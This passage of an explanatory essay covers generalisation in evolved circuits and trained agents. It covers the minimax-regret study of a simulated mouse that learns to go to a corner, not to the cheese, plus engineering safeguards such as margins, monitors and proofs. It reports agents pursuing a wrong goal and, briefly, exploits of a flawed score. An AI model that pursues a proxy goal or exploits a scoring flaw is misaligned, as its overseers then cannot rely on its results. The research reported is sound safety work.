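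Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon followed this up in *Facilitated Variation* (2008) by giving such circuits new goals. The circuits adapted faster than ones evolved under a fixed goal when the new goal recombined sub-problems from their earlier goals, but not when its sub-problems were new. Even when they adapted faster, they needed further generations of selection before they could do the new task. An artifact evolved once and then put into service would gain nothing from this ability unless people ran the search again.

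*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017), by Kostas Kouvaris, Jeff Clune and colleagues, explains such results using learning theory. In their model, a network of interacting genes determines an organism's traits, and selection favours different patterns of traits at different times. The patterns share an underlying structure. Evolution can either find that structure or merely memorize the patterns it has already met, which is overfitting. Kouvaris and colleagues found that several standard remedies for overfitting have counterparts that also help evolution:

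| Remedy in machine learning | Counterpart in evolution |
|---|---|
| Training on varied examples | Environments that keep changing |
| Adding noise to the examples | Random variation in the environment |
| Penalizing large or numerous weights | A cost for connections between genes |

The last of these discourages complicated networks that fit past environments too closely. All three remedies help only when past and future environments share something that a simple network can capture.

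Gordon and Bentley summarize experiments that tested whether evolved arithmetic circuits generalise to cases left out during evolution. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve multipliers for two- and three-bit numbers using only part of the multiplication table. The circuits never generalised to the rest, even when the program chose a new random part in every generation. Circuits for square roots sometimes did generalise, when the missing cases mostly affected the least important digits. Another group suggested that the multipliers failed because every entry in a multiplication table matters equally, whereas data such as photographs contain much redundant information.

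### Minimax regret

Varied training prevents goal misgeneralization only if some of the cases require different behavior for the intended goal than for rival goals, and such cases may be rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

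Suppose that finding the cheese is worth 1 point and that the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never finds the cheese elsewhere by accident, averages 0.999 points, while a mouse that seeks cheese averages 1. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.001 of it could produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the rival goal can perform well enough to pass if the share of mazes that separate the goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is.

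They propose replacing the average score with *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. For a policy π in a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected reward. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over π, max over Λ: regret(π, Λ)

A second program, the adversary, chooses the mix of levels, Λ, to make the agent's regret as large as possible. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 999 mazes and 1 in the remaining maze. Its average regret across all 1,000 mazes is only 0.001, but the adversary presents only the maze where it fails, which raises the average to 1. Once the mouse learns to seek cheese, its regret in that maze falls to 0 and the adversary switches to levels that expose other weaknesses. Hillis's test lists worked in a similar way.

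Subtracting the mouse's score from the best possible score matters because some mazes are impossible. An adversary that sought only low scores could fill the training with mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret is zero in those mazes because no mouse could do better.

An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If the method trains an agent to a worst-case regret of at most ε, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels, including whatever mix of them it meets after training. This guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect, and it needs adjusting if the agent can see only part of the level.

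### Where regret-based training worked and failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly generated levels with two existing methods that approximate minimax regret. PLR⊥ generates levels at random and keeps replaying those with high regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to these levels to create new ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. The researchers tried two: the agent's highest score so far on that level, and the exact value from a program that solved the maze.

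In the cheese-and-corner mazes, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based versions succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training succeeded only when the two were apart in about 1% of levels. The most advanced combination, ACCEL with exact scores, generalised well in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

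The third task caused the most trouble. The mouse collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key, but in the rare levels, which had 10 keys and 3 chests, this wasted time. With so few chests, the mouse seldom got a high score by chance. Its highest score so far therefore underestimated the best possible score, which made the regret estimate for these levels too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

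The adversary also has to be able to find the rare levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals, so if training started with no such levels, the adversary had nothing to amplify. In a further test with edits that could create them, ACCEL prevented the failure even when there were none at the start.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method is more useful than adding cases by hand because nobody has to know the rival goal in advance. However, the reward must be correct in the rare levels. If it is wrong there, the adversary may concentrate training on the levels where the reward reinforces the wrong behavior. Regret-based training remedies goal misgeneralization but not specification exploitation, which people must fix by correcting the score, as AlphaEvolve's users did when they found exploits.

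### Limits, margins, checks and proofs

Engineers do not test a design in every condition either. Gordon and Bentley explain that designers of digital circuits avoid the need by treating groups of transistors as perfect logic gates. This is accurate as long as every signal settles before the next step uses it, which the manufacturer guarantees within a stated range of temperatures and voltages. The design should then work on any chip of that type within those limits, including chips it was never tested on.

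Somebody has to know which conditions matter, and why, to state operating limits. A search records only the conditions in which a candidate scored well. Thompson could measure the evolved tone discriminator's temperature range, but only once he suspected that temperature mattered.

A safety margin requires a quantity that determines when the artifact fails. If the slowest path through a digital circuit takes 8 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 10, the path can become 25% slower before anything goes wrong. Whitley and colleagues measured a difference of nearly 6% between four chips of the same model, which would be harmless with that margin. A perfect score doesn't show how much margin a candidate has, because one on the edge of failure can score as well as one with plenty of room. People can add a margin to the score, but they have to choose the quantity first. Margins also reduce performance.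 The original tone discriminator needed only 32 cells because it didn't follow the conventions that give digital circuits their margins.

A run-time check needs an explicit assumption to test and a safe response if that assumption fails. Some chips carry monitors that detect when a signal arrives late, so that the chip can slow its clock or change its voltage. Ariane 5's software also detected its error, but it was designed to respond by shutting down the unit. For an evolved circuit or a trained agent, people can check whether conditions resemble those of the search, but they may not know which differences matter. A strict check will raise many false alarms, and a loose one will miss the change that causes the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an approach in which an agent recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, although asking has some downside. In CoinRun,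 this would help only if the agent treated a coin in an unusual place as unfamiliar.

A formal proof can cover every case, and AI systems can sometimes write one, as they did for AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets. But people have to define success exactly and also describe the conditions the program will run in. For example, a proof that treats transistors as perfect gates does not apply to a chip too hot for its voltages to settle.

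Engineers can apply some of these protections to evolutionary search. They can restrict a search to clocked logic gates, so that the manufacturer's guarantee covers whatever it finds, but this excludes unconventional designs that might be smaller. Alternatively, they can surround an evolved circuit with a monitor that resets it after a failure. The monitor may be simple enough to prove correct even if nobody fully understands the circuit.

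### Conditions that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the condition, or at least building a generator that can produce it. Layzell found that some evolved oscillators depended on a soldering iron. Tests based on Thompson's seven conditions might have caught this, because those conditions included nearby electronics. The same oscillators also depended on the order in which a program set the switches on a circuit board. Thompson's conditions did not include that order, and few engineers would have thought of it as an operating condition.

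The regret adversary has the same limitation. It can search a huge number of mazes for one that exposes the wrong goal, but it can only rearrange what the mazes contain. If all the cheese is yellow, no arrangement of walls and cheese will show whether the mouse is seeking cheese or yellow objects. To reveal the difference, someone would have to build a generator that also varies colours.

Engineers' methods also fail when the specification omits a condition that matters. The specification for Ariane 5's inertial units left out the rocket's trajectory, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the accident. However, a designer can ask what conditions each part of a system depends on, and sometimes finds one that wasn't listed.

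When an unlisted condition appears, people can run the search again. Thompson's circuit needed only 100 more generations to work perfectly on a new patch of silicon. But someone has to notice the failure and be able to score candidates in the new conditions, and it has to be safe for the artifact to fail in the meantime. Gordon and Bentley report that spacecraft engineers had considered letting hardware re-evolve itself during a mission, but had explored this only for non-critical systems such as sensor processing, because nobody could validate what evolution would produce.
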